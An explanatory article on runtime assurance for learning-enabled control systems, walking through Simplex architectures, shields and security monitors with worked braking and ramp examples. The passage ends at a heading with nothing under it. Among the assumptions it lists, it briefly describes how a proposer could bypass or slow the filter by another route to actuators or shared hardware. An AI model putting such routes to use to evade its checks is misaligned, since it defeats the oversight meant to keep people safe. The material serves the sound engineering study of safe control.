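# Does separating a learned goal proposer from a verified executor keep capable agents safe?

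## What is being separated from what?

Some automated agents have two parts. The first, the proposer, learns from data or from trial and error and suggests what to do next. The second does not learn, and engineers write it by hand and check it before use. Every suggestion must go through this second part before the agent acts. It is a filter if it passes, blocks or changes suggestions, and an executor if it carries out accepted ones.

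Control engineers use the term runtime assurance for keeping a system safe by checking and overriding an unverified component while it runs. Engineers in different fields have often reinvented the idea, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists sandboxing, emergency braking and conflict resolution among its other names. Machine learning has made it more attractive, because nobody can yet verify a large neural network as thoroughly as a short braking routine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement as a separation of capability from authority. The learned controller supplies the capability, and it keeps its authority over the physical system only while the safety conditions hold. The question is whether that is enough to keep an agent safe, especially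 when the agent is very capable and has learned with the overriding component in place.

### A car, a wall and a braking program

Suppose a car is driving straight towards a wall. A neural network proposes a speed ten times a second. A short program reads the distance to the wall, d, and the current speed, v, and can apply the brakes, which slow the car by b metres per second every second. With the brakes on, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The program passes a proposal only if d will still be at least v²/(2b) a tenth of a second later; otherwise it brakes. At 20 metres per second, with b equal to 8, the car must start braking at least 25 metres from the wall.

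NVIDIA describes a commercial system similar to this car's in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a neural system trained end to end does the core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. This is the company's own description of a driver-assistance product, and it includes no proof.

The car's *state* is the set of quantities that determine what can happen next, here d and v. An *action* is what the agent can choose at each step, here a speed. A *policy*, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that gives an action for every state. After each step, the designers' software computes a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened, such as one point per metre of progress. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the expected total of these rewards. This total is usually the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at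 step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *model* is a mathematical description of how actions change the state. The car's model consists of little more than the braking rate and the laws of motion. A *specification* is a formal statement of what must never happen, which for the car is d reaching zero. *Verification* shows that a program meets its specification, given the model. Hobbs and colleagues write that verification answers the question "Did we build the system right?", while validation answers "Did we build the right system?"

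The filter has to keep the system inside the recoverable set, the states from which some available control can keep it safe forever. This set is smaller than the set of states that satisfy the specification now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. For the car, the recoverable set is given by d ≥ v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the maximum braking deceleration.

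*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the argument. It defines a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if engineers have verified action a as safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. An action gets a 1 only if every state it could lead to satisfies the specification and has at least one verified action. By induction, an agent that starts in a state with a verified action and takes only verified actions will always have another one available, and will reach only states that satisfy the specification. The function may return 0 for a harmless action, but it must never return 1 for a dangerous one.

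### Where the split can go

The bluntest design is the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module transfers control from the learner, an untrusted advanced controller, to a trusted baseline controller. The learner's actions go through unchanged until the switch, after which it has no influence until control returns to it. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the untrusted controller typically performs better but has no safety guarantee, and engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use.

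A gentler filter leaves the learner in control and corrects individual actions. Krasowski and colleagues divide these methods into three types. Action replacement swaps an unverified action for a safe one, either drawn at random from the verified actions or supplied by a failsafe controller. Action projection substitutes the verified action closest to the one the learner proposed. For example, if the learner proposes too high a speed for a car, projection lowers it to the highest speed from which the car can still stop. Action masking removes unverified actions before the learner chooses. These methods overlap with switching, since replacement by a failsafe controller amounts to a switch that lasts one step. Zheng and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, correcting local violations and transferring control fully when the assumptions behind the learner's operation fail.

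In the remaining design, the learner proposes a goal and the executor chooses the actions to reach it. An option, a skill lasting several steps, can serve as the executor if engineers have fixed and checked it. *Where to go next* (Brito, Everett and colleagues, 2021) trains a policy that recommends a nearby position to a robot moving among pedestrians. A model predictive controller then drives the robot towards that position by repeatedly optimising a short stretch of future motion under constraints and applying the first step. The paper states that the collision constraints hold "if a feasible solution is found".

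A newer system of the same type, described in *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026), shows how much that proviso matters. A learned policy sets subgoals up to 1.35 metres away, and a constrained controller pursues each one for up to four steps of a tenth of a second. Over 500 simulated episodes in five scenarios, the robot reached its destination in 77.4% of cases but collided or left the permitted area in 19.2%, even though a model-based controller issued every command. The learned subgoals did help, since the same type of controller had a collision rate of 31.2% when it steered straight for the final destination.

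The design allows this in several ways, so the executor is constrained but not yet verified. The controller assumes that each obstacle will keep a constant velocity, while the simulated obstacles can change speed and direction. It treats most of its barrier conditions, which restrict how the robot may approach an obstacle, as penalties rather than hard limits, because with hard limits the optimiser would more often find no solution. When the optimiser fails anyway, as it did in about 4% of calls, the robot switches to a recovery manoeuvre or plain braking, and Hajizadeh and colleagues say that neither carries the guarantee.

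A hierarchy alone does not separate a learned proposer from a verified executor either. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an upper policy sets subgoals and a lower policy pursues them, but every part of the system is learned, including the cost model that estimates whether a subgoal is safe. If that cost model were its only guide, the upper policy could learn to place subgoals in safe spots that the lower policy could not reach, such as behind an obstacle.

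| | Switching | Correcting actions | Executing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's output | An action | An action | A goal or subgoal |
| Source of the action if the proposal passes | Proposer | Proposer | Executor |
| Source of the action if it fails | Baseline controller | Filter | Executor, after it changes or refuses the goal |
| Proposer's influence after an intervention | None until control returns | Under projection, the proposal still shapes the result | Choice of the next goal |
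| In the car | The program brakes | The program lowers the requested speed | The network names a parking space and the program drives there |

An intervention, in the table and elsewhere, is one occasion on which the filter blocks or changes a proposal.

### What a proof about the filter covers

People who call such a system safe may mean that the specified property holds (the car never touches the wall), that the proposer has learned to behave well (the network slows down for walls by itself), or that the outcome is acceptable to the people it affects. A proof about the filter directly supports only the first claim.

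According to Hobbs and colleagues, the guarantee of an assured filter holds for any primary controller, so engineers can replace the controller without repeating the verification. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't show whether a proposer is good or bad. Their tutorial demonstrates its filters on a controller that always commands full acceleration towards the obstacle, and the vehicle still stays safe. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly present runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, and warn against using it as a substitute for having some confidence in the primary controller.

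Behaviour can also satisfy its specification and still be unacceptable, because specifications are usually narrower than what people care about. Krasowski and colleagues note that practitioners often weaken theirs to "legal or passive safety", under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else is not a violation, so a car can meet the specification and still be in a crash. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies another gap, which is that earlier filters for vehicles concentrate on collisions, road boundaries and local manoeuvres. Its own filter tests whether a high-level command leaves the mission feasible, with checkpoints still within reach, restricted regions avoidable and enough of the budget left. This brings the specified property closer to what the operator wants, but someone still has to specify it.

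Users may also switch off a filter they find unacceptable, and then lose its protection. The F-16 has an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that, during the system's development, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even the claim about the specified property depends on assumptions that the proof does not establish. Somebody has to support them by measurement, testing or a separate proof. If the model is wrong, the inputs are wrong or the specification omits a harm, the filter can pass something harmful while working exactly as verified. Five assumptions matter most.

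1. *The model covers what the real system does.* It may be simpler than reality, but Krasowski and colleagues require it to over-approximate, meaning that it includes every safety-relevant behaviour the real system could show. Suppose the program assumes b = 8 and rain has reduced the true figure to 4. The car now needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It starts braking at 25 and hits the wall at about 14 metres per second.

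2. *The inputs are right.* If the distance sensor reads five metres too long, the same car on a dry road hits the wall at about 9 metres per second. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh estimates of the state, with justified bounds on their error, among the things a filter needs besides a correct optimisation. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a pedestrian who is missing from the scene graph, the structured description of objects and relations that the later stages reason about. Every later step can then be formally correct about a world that does not exist.

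3. *The specification names the harm.* The braking program protects the car from the wall and does nothing for a cyclist close behind when it brakes hard. Writing a better specification is difficult, as Zheng and colleagues explain, because an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone has settled the context, the uncertainty and the operating mode.

4. *The answer arrives in time.* At 20 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second uses up two metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) describes the trade-off. Conditions that engineers compute in advance are cheap to check, but they are only as good as the certificates behind them, while some designs that verify commands during operation need a stored safe profile for the occasions when time runs out. In *OASIS* the controller took 36 milliseconds on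 average, within a cycle of 100, on a desktop-class processor. An average is no upper bound, and a proof needs the bound.

5. *The proposer has no other route to the world.* Every action has to pass through the filter. If the network can also send commands straight to the brakes or the engine, the inequality no longer constrains the car. The route can be indirect, too: a network that shares a processor with the braking program may slow the program down without sending any command at all. *Physical AI* mentions reserved memory bandwidth and separate real-time controllers as ways to keep the two apart.

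## How does the Simplex architecture keep an untrusted controller within safe limits?

Factories and defence systems were running on outdated software because replacing it was too risky. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to address this problem, which was unrelated to machine learning. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a research department that had found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality. The plant never adopted it because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars, and the line manager did not want another.

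The standard safeguard was to run copies of the same program on several computers and follow the majority. This doesn't help against a design error, because every copy contains it. It also makes upgrades difficult, because the old majority outvotes an upgraded minority, while a single bug in an upgraded majority can bring down the system. Sha and colleagues therefore stopped requiring the redundant programs to agree. Two controllers may issue different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. This allows a simple, well-understood controller to back up a complicated new one.

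Sha and colleagues demonstrated the Simplex architecture with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a computer keeps correcting its balance. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

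In a learning system, the untrusted controller is the neural network rather than a risky upgrade. Zheng and colleagues still use Simplex as the run-time layer of their 2026 proposal for machines that rely on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models.

### The switching rule and its proof

A Simplex system has three parts. The advanced controller is the proposer, the decision module is the filter, and the baseline controller is a simpler program that engineers have verified.

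Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small trusted program stops it from altering the items, checks that the result is in order, and switches to the slow routine if the check fails or time runs out. Commands to a machine are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is the right one, but it is enough to know what state it leads to. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and to give every other command "the benefit of doubt".

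The decision module therefore needs to know which states are acceptable. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows one step after action a in state s, and let β(s) be the baseline controller's action in s. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the baseline controller's recoverable region, R, as the largest set of states with two properties:

- No state in R violates the specification.
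- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

R may be smaller than the full recoverable set because it contains only the states from which this particular baseline controller keeps the system safe.

When the proposer suggests action a in state s, the module computes the resulting state, f(s, a). If that state is in R, the module passes the proposal. Otherwise it executes β(s).

The proof is a short induction, as it was for verified actions. Suppose the system is in R after t steps. If the module passes the next proposal, the next state is in R because the module checked this before passing it. If it rejects the proposal, the next state is in R by the second property. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it, and by the first property it never violates the specification.

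The proof holds for any proposer, but the module must check each proposal one step ahead, because rejecting it after the system has left R may be too late. If the system can cross a limit and return within one step, the module must also check the motion between steps.

The 1995 design lets new, untrusted code communicate with the rest of the plant only through a trusted safety unit, to keep the code from bypassing the trusted parts. Engineers can give the safety unit a higher processor priority to keep the new code from delaying it.

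### The rule applied to a braking car

Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and its decision module runs every half second. The proposer commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the baseline controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. We assume for now that both figures are correct.

If the module passes the proposal, the car will accelerate for half a second before the module can intervene again. In that time it travels

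10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 metres

and reaches 11 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes another

11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres.

The module therefore passes the proposal only if the wall is at least 17.35 metres away.

Suppose the wall is 17 metres away. The car could still stop within 10 metres if it braked at once, but the proposal fails the test by 35 centimetres, so the module applies the brakes at full power. A milder command, holding the speed at 10 metres per second, would also have been safe because it needed only 15 metres. However, the basic design can only choose between the proposal and the baseline controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such abrupt interventions can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable.

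### How the module knows which states are recoverable

Engineers can compute R in advance and store it as a formula, which for the car is d ≥ v²/(2b). Such a formula is harder to find for a more complicated machine. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the methods generally do not scale to systems with many variables, and the sets they produce may be far smaller than the largest possible one.

The alternative is to simulate the baseline controller while the system runs. The module starts from the state that the proposal would lead to and simulates the baseline controller for a fixed number of steps. It passes the proposal if no simulated state violates the specification and the last one lies in a *backup set*, a small set of states in which the system can safely remain. For a car, the backup set can be standing still short of the wall. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup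 set may be a circular holding pattern. A spacecraft's may be a range of orbits that keep clear of other objects.

Simulation is usually feasible even when nobody can compute R in advance. It is also easier to adapt to changing surroundings, because engineers can update the simulation without recomputing the whole set. However, it takes more time at each step, and long simulations are less accurate because small errors grow. A simulation also checks only a finite number of moments, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove that the system stays safe between them. They suggest using finer time steps or adding an extra margin.

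The two methods can work together. If engineers can establish a larger backup set in advance, the simulated rescue doesn't have to go as far to reach it. For the braking car, the methods give the same answer, because a simulation of full braking would also produce a stopping distance of v²/(2b).

When the computed region is too small, the system remains safe, but the module wastes some of the proposer's ability by switching to the baseline controller in states that were recoverable. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce this waste by enlarging the region during operation. When a proposal would take the system outside the known region, their module gives control to the baseline controller as usual, then analyses the state that the proposal would have reached. If it can prove the baseline controller safe from there, it adds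 that state, and all the states that can follow it, to the region, so the next similar proposal will pass. If the proof fails, the module searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the known region.

This works because the software needs proofs only for the states that a particular proposer tends to visit. Maderbacher and colleagues also criticise much of the earlier work for assuming a verified baseline controller and a correct switching rule. The guarantee does not hold unless someone has verified both.

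### When control can return to the proposer

In the original design, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This makes sense for a buggy upgrade, but it wastes a learned controller that is good most of the time, and in a car one rejected proposal could end the journey.

The simplest automatic rule returns control as soon as a proposal passes again. Here is what happens to the car that was 17 metres from the wall if its proposer keeps asking for the same acceleration:

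| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance the proposal needs (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.00 | 10.0 | 17.35 | Brake |
| 0.5 | 12.63 | 7.5 | 11.23 | Accelerate |
| 1.0 | 8.63 | 8.5 | 13.53 | Brake |
| 1.5 | 5.00 | 6.0 | 8.15 | Brake |
| 2.0 | 2.63 | 3.5 | 4.03 | Brake |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.15 | Accelerate |

The car never hits the wall, as the proof promises, but it lurches between full braking and acceleration. Control engineers call this chatter.

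One remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues do this with a simulated rover that drives at up to 0.8 metres per second and must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles. At full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. For other systems, they simulate the proposer for several steps and return control only if none of those steps would trigger another intervention. Neither condition affects the safety proof, as long as control never returns when the proposer's action would fail the ordinary test.

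Frequent switching can also make a system unstable, even if each controller is stable by itself. A controller is stable if it brings the system back to its intended course after a disturbance. Suppose one controller steers a robot back towards its path but lets its heading swing, while the other straightens the heading but lets the robot drift. Either controller would eventually bring the robot back on course if left running. But if the module switches between them at the wrong moments, each can undo the other's progress, and the swings can grow.

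The induction proof guarantees only that such swings stay inside R, not that they never happen. If engineers estimated R from a sample of simulations, without proving that the baseline controller keeps the system inside it, the swings may carry the system out of R.

A common remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period the system must spend under one controller before switching. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) calculated one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The proposer was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data. The baseline controller was a standard steering method with a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second. The team simulated the baseline controller about 1.2 million times from different starting positions. In the region they judged recoverable, it never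 strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path and took at most 12.45 seconds to settle, so they set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds.

The next comparison used a track with square corners, with 30 simulated runs for each controller. A deliberately undertrained network strayed up to 2.753 metres from the path when it drove alone, but no more than 0.936 metres inside the Simplex system. The fully trained network's maximum deviation fell from 1.375 metres alone to 0.708 metres inside the Simplex system. Both networks therefore met the 1-metre requirement only inside the Simplex system.

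On this track, the protection removed almost all of the network's speed advantage. The fully trained network averaged 0.730 metres per second alone and 0.492 inside the Simplex system, while the baseline controller alone averaged 0.490 and stayed closer to the path. At half a metre per second, the robot covers about 6 metres in one dwell time, which is most of one side of the track, so it spent much of each straight under the slower controller. On a gently curving track, where the network rarely needed correction, the Simplex system was about 9% faster than the baseline controller.

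Both square-track deviations also exceeded the computed limit of 0.681 metres. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger one to sharp turns that their simulations had not covered. The robot stayed within its 1-metre limit because of spare margin rather than a proof.

### Black-Box Simplex: a baseline controller that nobody has verified

The basic design needs a baseline controller simple enough to verify. Some of the best methods for escaping danger are too complex to verify, including model predictive control, randomised path search and neural networks. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) shows how to use them as baseline controllers. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning physical machines under computer control.) The design is called Black-Box Simplex because it treats both controllers as black boxes, relying on safety checks at run time instead of verifying the baseline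 controller in advance.

In this design the baseline controller is a second proposer. Its job is to suggest a rescue plan, a finite list of commands that would bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next action.
2. The baseline controller proposes a rescue plan that would begin after that action.
3. The decision module predicts what would happen if the system took the action and then followed the plan.
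4. If every predicted state satisfies the specification and the last one is safe to remain in, the module executes the action and stores the plan.
5. If not, the module discards both and executes the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

Suppose the braking car is now 17.4 metres from the wall. The advanced controller proposes to accelerate, and the baseline controller proposes to brake fully afterwards until the car stops. Together these need 17.35 metres, so the module passes the acceleration and stores the braking plan. Half a second later the advanced controller proposes to accelerate again, but the baseline controller malfunctions and proposes to coast. The check fails, and the module begins the stored braking plan. The car stops 5 centimetres from the wall, even though both controllers' latest proposals were dangerous.

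The induction proof now shows that the module has, at every step, a checked plan that is valid from the current state. The proof requires one valid plan at the start. If a new action and plan pass the check, the new plan is valid once the action is over. If they fail, the system executes the first command of the old plan, and the rest of that plan is still valid. When a plan runs out, the system is in a state where it can safely remain. The advanced controller therefore keeps control as long as each of its proposals comes with a rescue plan that passes the check.

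*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* reports case studies with groups of robots and groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. Model predictive control supplied the rescue plans for the robots, and neural networks supplied them for the aircraft. The aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

Engineers no longer have to trust either controller, but they still have to trust the decision module, the model it uses for predictions, the measurement of the current state, and the claim that the final states are safe to remain in. This design requires more computation at every step, since the baseline controller must produce a whole plan and the module must check all of it before the deadline. If the plan or the check is late, the module has to use the stored plan.

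This design can also be over-cautious in a new way, because the module rejects a harmless proposal whenever the baseline controller fails to find a rescue plan for it. Stored plans are also fixed, while an ordinary baseline controller reads the current state at each step and corrects for disturbances such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch. The module therefore has to allow for all such disturbances over the full length of the plan, and it accepts fewer proposals as the range of possible outcomes widens.

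### Neural Simplex: retraining after an intervention

The proposer in a basic Simplex system doesn't improve. If a network makes an unrecoverable proposal near a certain obstacle, it will probably make the same proposal on the next visit. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design retrains the network while the baseline controller is in control.

After a switch, the network keeps computing proposals, but they no longer reach the machine. At each step, a simulation predicts where the network's proposal would have led. If the proposal would have triggered the switch, the training software gives it a large penalty (−20,000 points for the rover). Otherwise, the proposal receives the ordinary reward for performance. The software then adjusts the network using a pool of these examples. It never trains the network on the baseline controller's own actions, because the network might learn to imitate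 that controller's poor performance.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions in a field of 12 obstacles, and the baseline controller took over in 456 of these runs. It was in control for 70,974 steps in total, about 16 seconds per affected run, and the software updated the network once per step. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a baseline controller from 1,000 starting positions. Before retraining, the network made an unrecoverable proposal in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it made an unrecoverable proposal in 8 runs and reached its target in 970.

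The improvement was uneven. After the first 20,000 updates, the number of runs with unrecoverable proposals had fallen to 79, but the rover was still wandering when time ran out in 49 runs, up from 35. Part of the early gain in safety came with a loss of progress, which later updates recovered. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures measure how well the network learned one field.

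A second experiment used a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. An overdose is dangerous because the device cannot remove insulin, and its baseline controller can only turn off the pump. A state counts as recoverable if blood sugar will not fall too low with the pump off. Phan and colleagues began with a deliberately undertrained network, which triggered a switch to the baseline controller in 250 of the first 400 runs. After retraining, it triggered none in the remaining 9,600.

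The safety proof does not depend on this retraining. As in the basic design, engineers must trust the verified baseline controller, its recoverable region, the decision module, the model and the measured state. Removing these parts would remove the guarantee even after successful retraining, and the retrained rover still made an unrecoverable proposal in 8 of 1,000 runs.

Retraining uses computing power while the machine is operating, and it happens only while the slower baseline controller is in charge. The decision module also remains overcautious. If R is too small, the network receives penalties for harmless proposals and learns to avoid safe states.

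### Machines with several controllers

Many machines have several controllers that engineers might want to replace with learned ones. A rover, for example, may have one program that chooses destinations and another that steers. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses a rover that must never run out of power to show that giving each controller its own Simplex system is not enough.

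When the battery is low, the baseline controller for destinations sends the rover back to the last charging station. This is safe only if the journey back uses no more energy than the journey out. The baseline steering controller guarantees that, but the advanced one might take a longer route and run out of power on the way. Steering must therefore switch to its baseline at the same time as the choice of destination. To ensure this, engineers specify what each component assumes about the others and what it guarantees, and a switch in one component forces a switch in any other whose guarantee it now needs.

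## Which kinds of harm can a veto prevent?

The braking program and the Simplex architecture both enforce rules about what must never happen. Some requirements have a different form. For example, a delivery drone should eventually arrive, and a program that handles medical records should not reveal what is in them. Computer security researchers have worked out which of these requirements a filter can enforce.

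### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The monitor has a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do later or what it would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

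- Each run obeys or breaks the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three are *safety properties*, which have the form "this never happens".

Schneider describes such a monitor as a *security automaton*, a list of states with the steps that each one permits. One example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", which permits every step. Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", which permits everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops the program. This works only if engineers have identified every way the program can send a message.

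A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, such as a drone reaching its destination. However long the drone has flown without arriving, it could still arrive later, so the monitor can never conclude that it has broken the rule. Stopping the drone would only keep it from arriving. In Schneider's example, a customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

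Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because a drone that has not arrived after 30 minutes has definitely broken the rule. A monitor that can only stop the program still cannot enforce the deadline, since the clock keeps running. Schneider makes this point about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a shared resource. If the rule counted program steps instead, stopping the program would also stop the count, and the monitor could enforce it. So a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the monitor controls the events that would break it. For example, a car keeps rolling when its control program stops, so its filter must also control the brakes.

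A filter can still help with liveness by keeping the goal reachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) suggests preventing a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, though the proposer still has to direct it there.

Some rules about information fail the first of Schneider's conditions. Suppose two programs each read an applicant's salary and print "approved". One prints this for everybody, while the other prints it only for salaries above 50,000. Only the second program reveals anything about the salary, but a monitor that sees a single run cannot distinguish them, because they differ only in what they would have printed for a lower salary. In practice, monitors enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, so they also block messages that would have revealed nothing.

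### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker study a more powerful monitor, the *edit automaton*, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). It can suppress a program's actions or insert actions of its own. It can also hold actions back while the program continues as if they had gone through, then release them once the whole sequence obeys the rule.

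Suppose a rule requires any program that acts to eventually record an audit entry. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce it without also stopping programs that would have made the entry later. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding back every action until the program makes the entry, then releasing them all. If the program never makes the entry, nothing reaches the outside world, which satisfies the rule even though no audit takes place.

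This method does not work for every liveness property. For example, a rule might require a program to eventually close every file it opens. A program with two files could run forever, always opening one before closing the other. It satisfies the rule because it eventually closes each file, but at least one file is always open, so the monitor would never find a point where it could release the actions.

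Holding actions back also works only if the actions can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Database changes can often be delayed, unlike a car's steering commands. For physical machines, inserting actions is more useful than holding them back, as a Simplex system does when its baseline controller brakes.

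### Computing a shield by hand

A shield is a filter that lists the allowed actions in each state of a finite model. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one by treating safety as a game in which the agent chooses an action and the environment then produces the worst result the model allows.

The calculation begins with W₀, the set of all states that satisfy the specification. Each round keeps only the states that have at least one action whose possible results all lie in the current set:

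Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : for some action a, every possible next state is in Wₖ}

It ends when a round deletes nothing. The remaining states form the *winning region*, which is the recoverable set of the finite model.

Suppose a warehouse robot must not fall off a ledge at the end of an icy ramp. It can move forward or back, but on the ice it may slide forward when it tries to go back.

| State | Result of "forward" | Result of "back" | Deleted |
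|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | Hall | Dock | Never |
| Hall | Ramp | Dock | Never |
| Ramp | Ledge | Hall or ledge | Round 2 |
| Ledge | Fallen | Ramp or fallen | Round 1 |
| Fallen | – | – | At the start |

The fallen state violates the specification, so W₀ contains the other four states. Round 1 removes the ledge because both actions there can lead to a fall. Round 2 removes the ramp because both actions there can lead to the ledge. Round 3 removes nothing because the robot can still go back from the hall to the dock and stay there.

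The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the robot in the winning region. The robot may take either action in the dock, but in the hall it may only go back. The shield therefore blocks a step onto the ramp, even though the robot would still be two slides away from falling.

Specifications can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that must contain more than 0 and less than 100 litres, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The model's states therefore record the recent valve settings as well as the water level, much as Schneider's automaton records whether the program has read a file. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

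According to Könighofer and colleagues (2025), the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in it. They report that the best methods handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) reduce the work by analysing only the states an agent could reach soon. The analysis runs while the agent is still carrying out its previous decision, but it has no guaranteed finishing time, so the agent must be able to wait.

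### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that treats every possible slide as certain may block almost everything. A probabilistic shield uses the chance of each result instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and m(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve from s′. The sum covers all possible next states. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

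Suppose the robot slides forward 10% of the time when it tries to go back on the ramp or the ledge. From the hall it can return to the dock and stay there, so m(hall) = 0. Going back is the safest choice in the other two states, which gives

m(ramp) = 0.1 × m(ledge)

m(ledge) = 0.1 + 0.9 × m(ramp)

The solution gives a risk of about 0.011 for the ramp and 0.110 for the ledge. With δ = 0.05, the robot may now step from the hall onto the ramp but may not go forward from the ramp to the ledge.

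The threshold limits the risk of each decision, assuming the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but it doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. A robot that goes onto the ramp and back 100 times has about a 67% chance of falling, even though the shield allowed each trip. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their 2025 article. In their example, an agent may take a 10% risk at each of four steps, and the total risk is supposed to stay below 10%. Their shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could always avoid risk from then on. An agent that takes it every time has a 34% chance of a violation.

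Many probabilistic shields also count only violations within a fixed number of steps. This makes the calculation easier, but according to the 2022 paper on online shielding, an agent may then reach a state where every action is dangerous.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) limits the total by adding a risk budget to the state. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may receive less than its own m(s′).

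If the robot starts in the hall with a budget of 5%, the shield lets it take the ramp. When the robot tries to go back, it has a one-in-ten chance of sliding onto the ledge, and it must reserve a budget of 11% for that case. If it gets back to the hall, it has (0.05 − 0.1 × 0.11) / 0.9, or about 4.3%, left. After five trips without a slide, its budget is below the 1.1% that another trip needs, so the shield keeps it off the ramp. The total probability of a fall stays below 5%, however the proposer behaves.

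*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler form of accounting. It sets a risk allowance for each step in advance and requires the allowances to total no more than the limit for the whole run.

### Changing an action as little as possible

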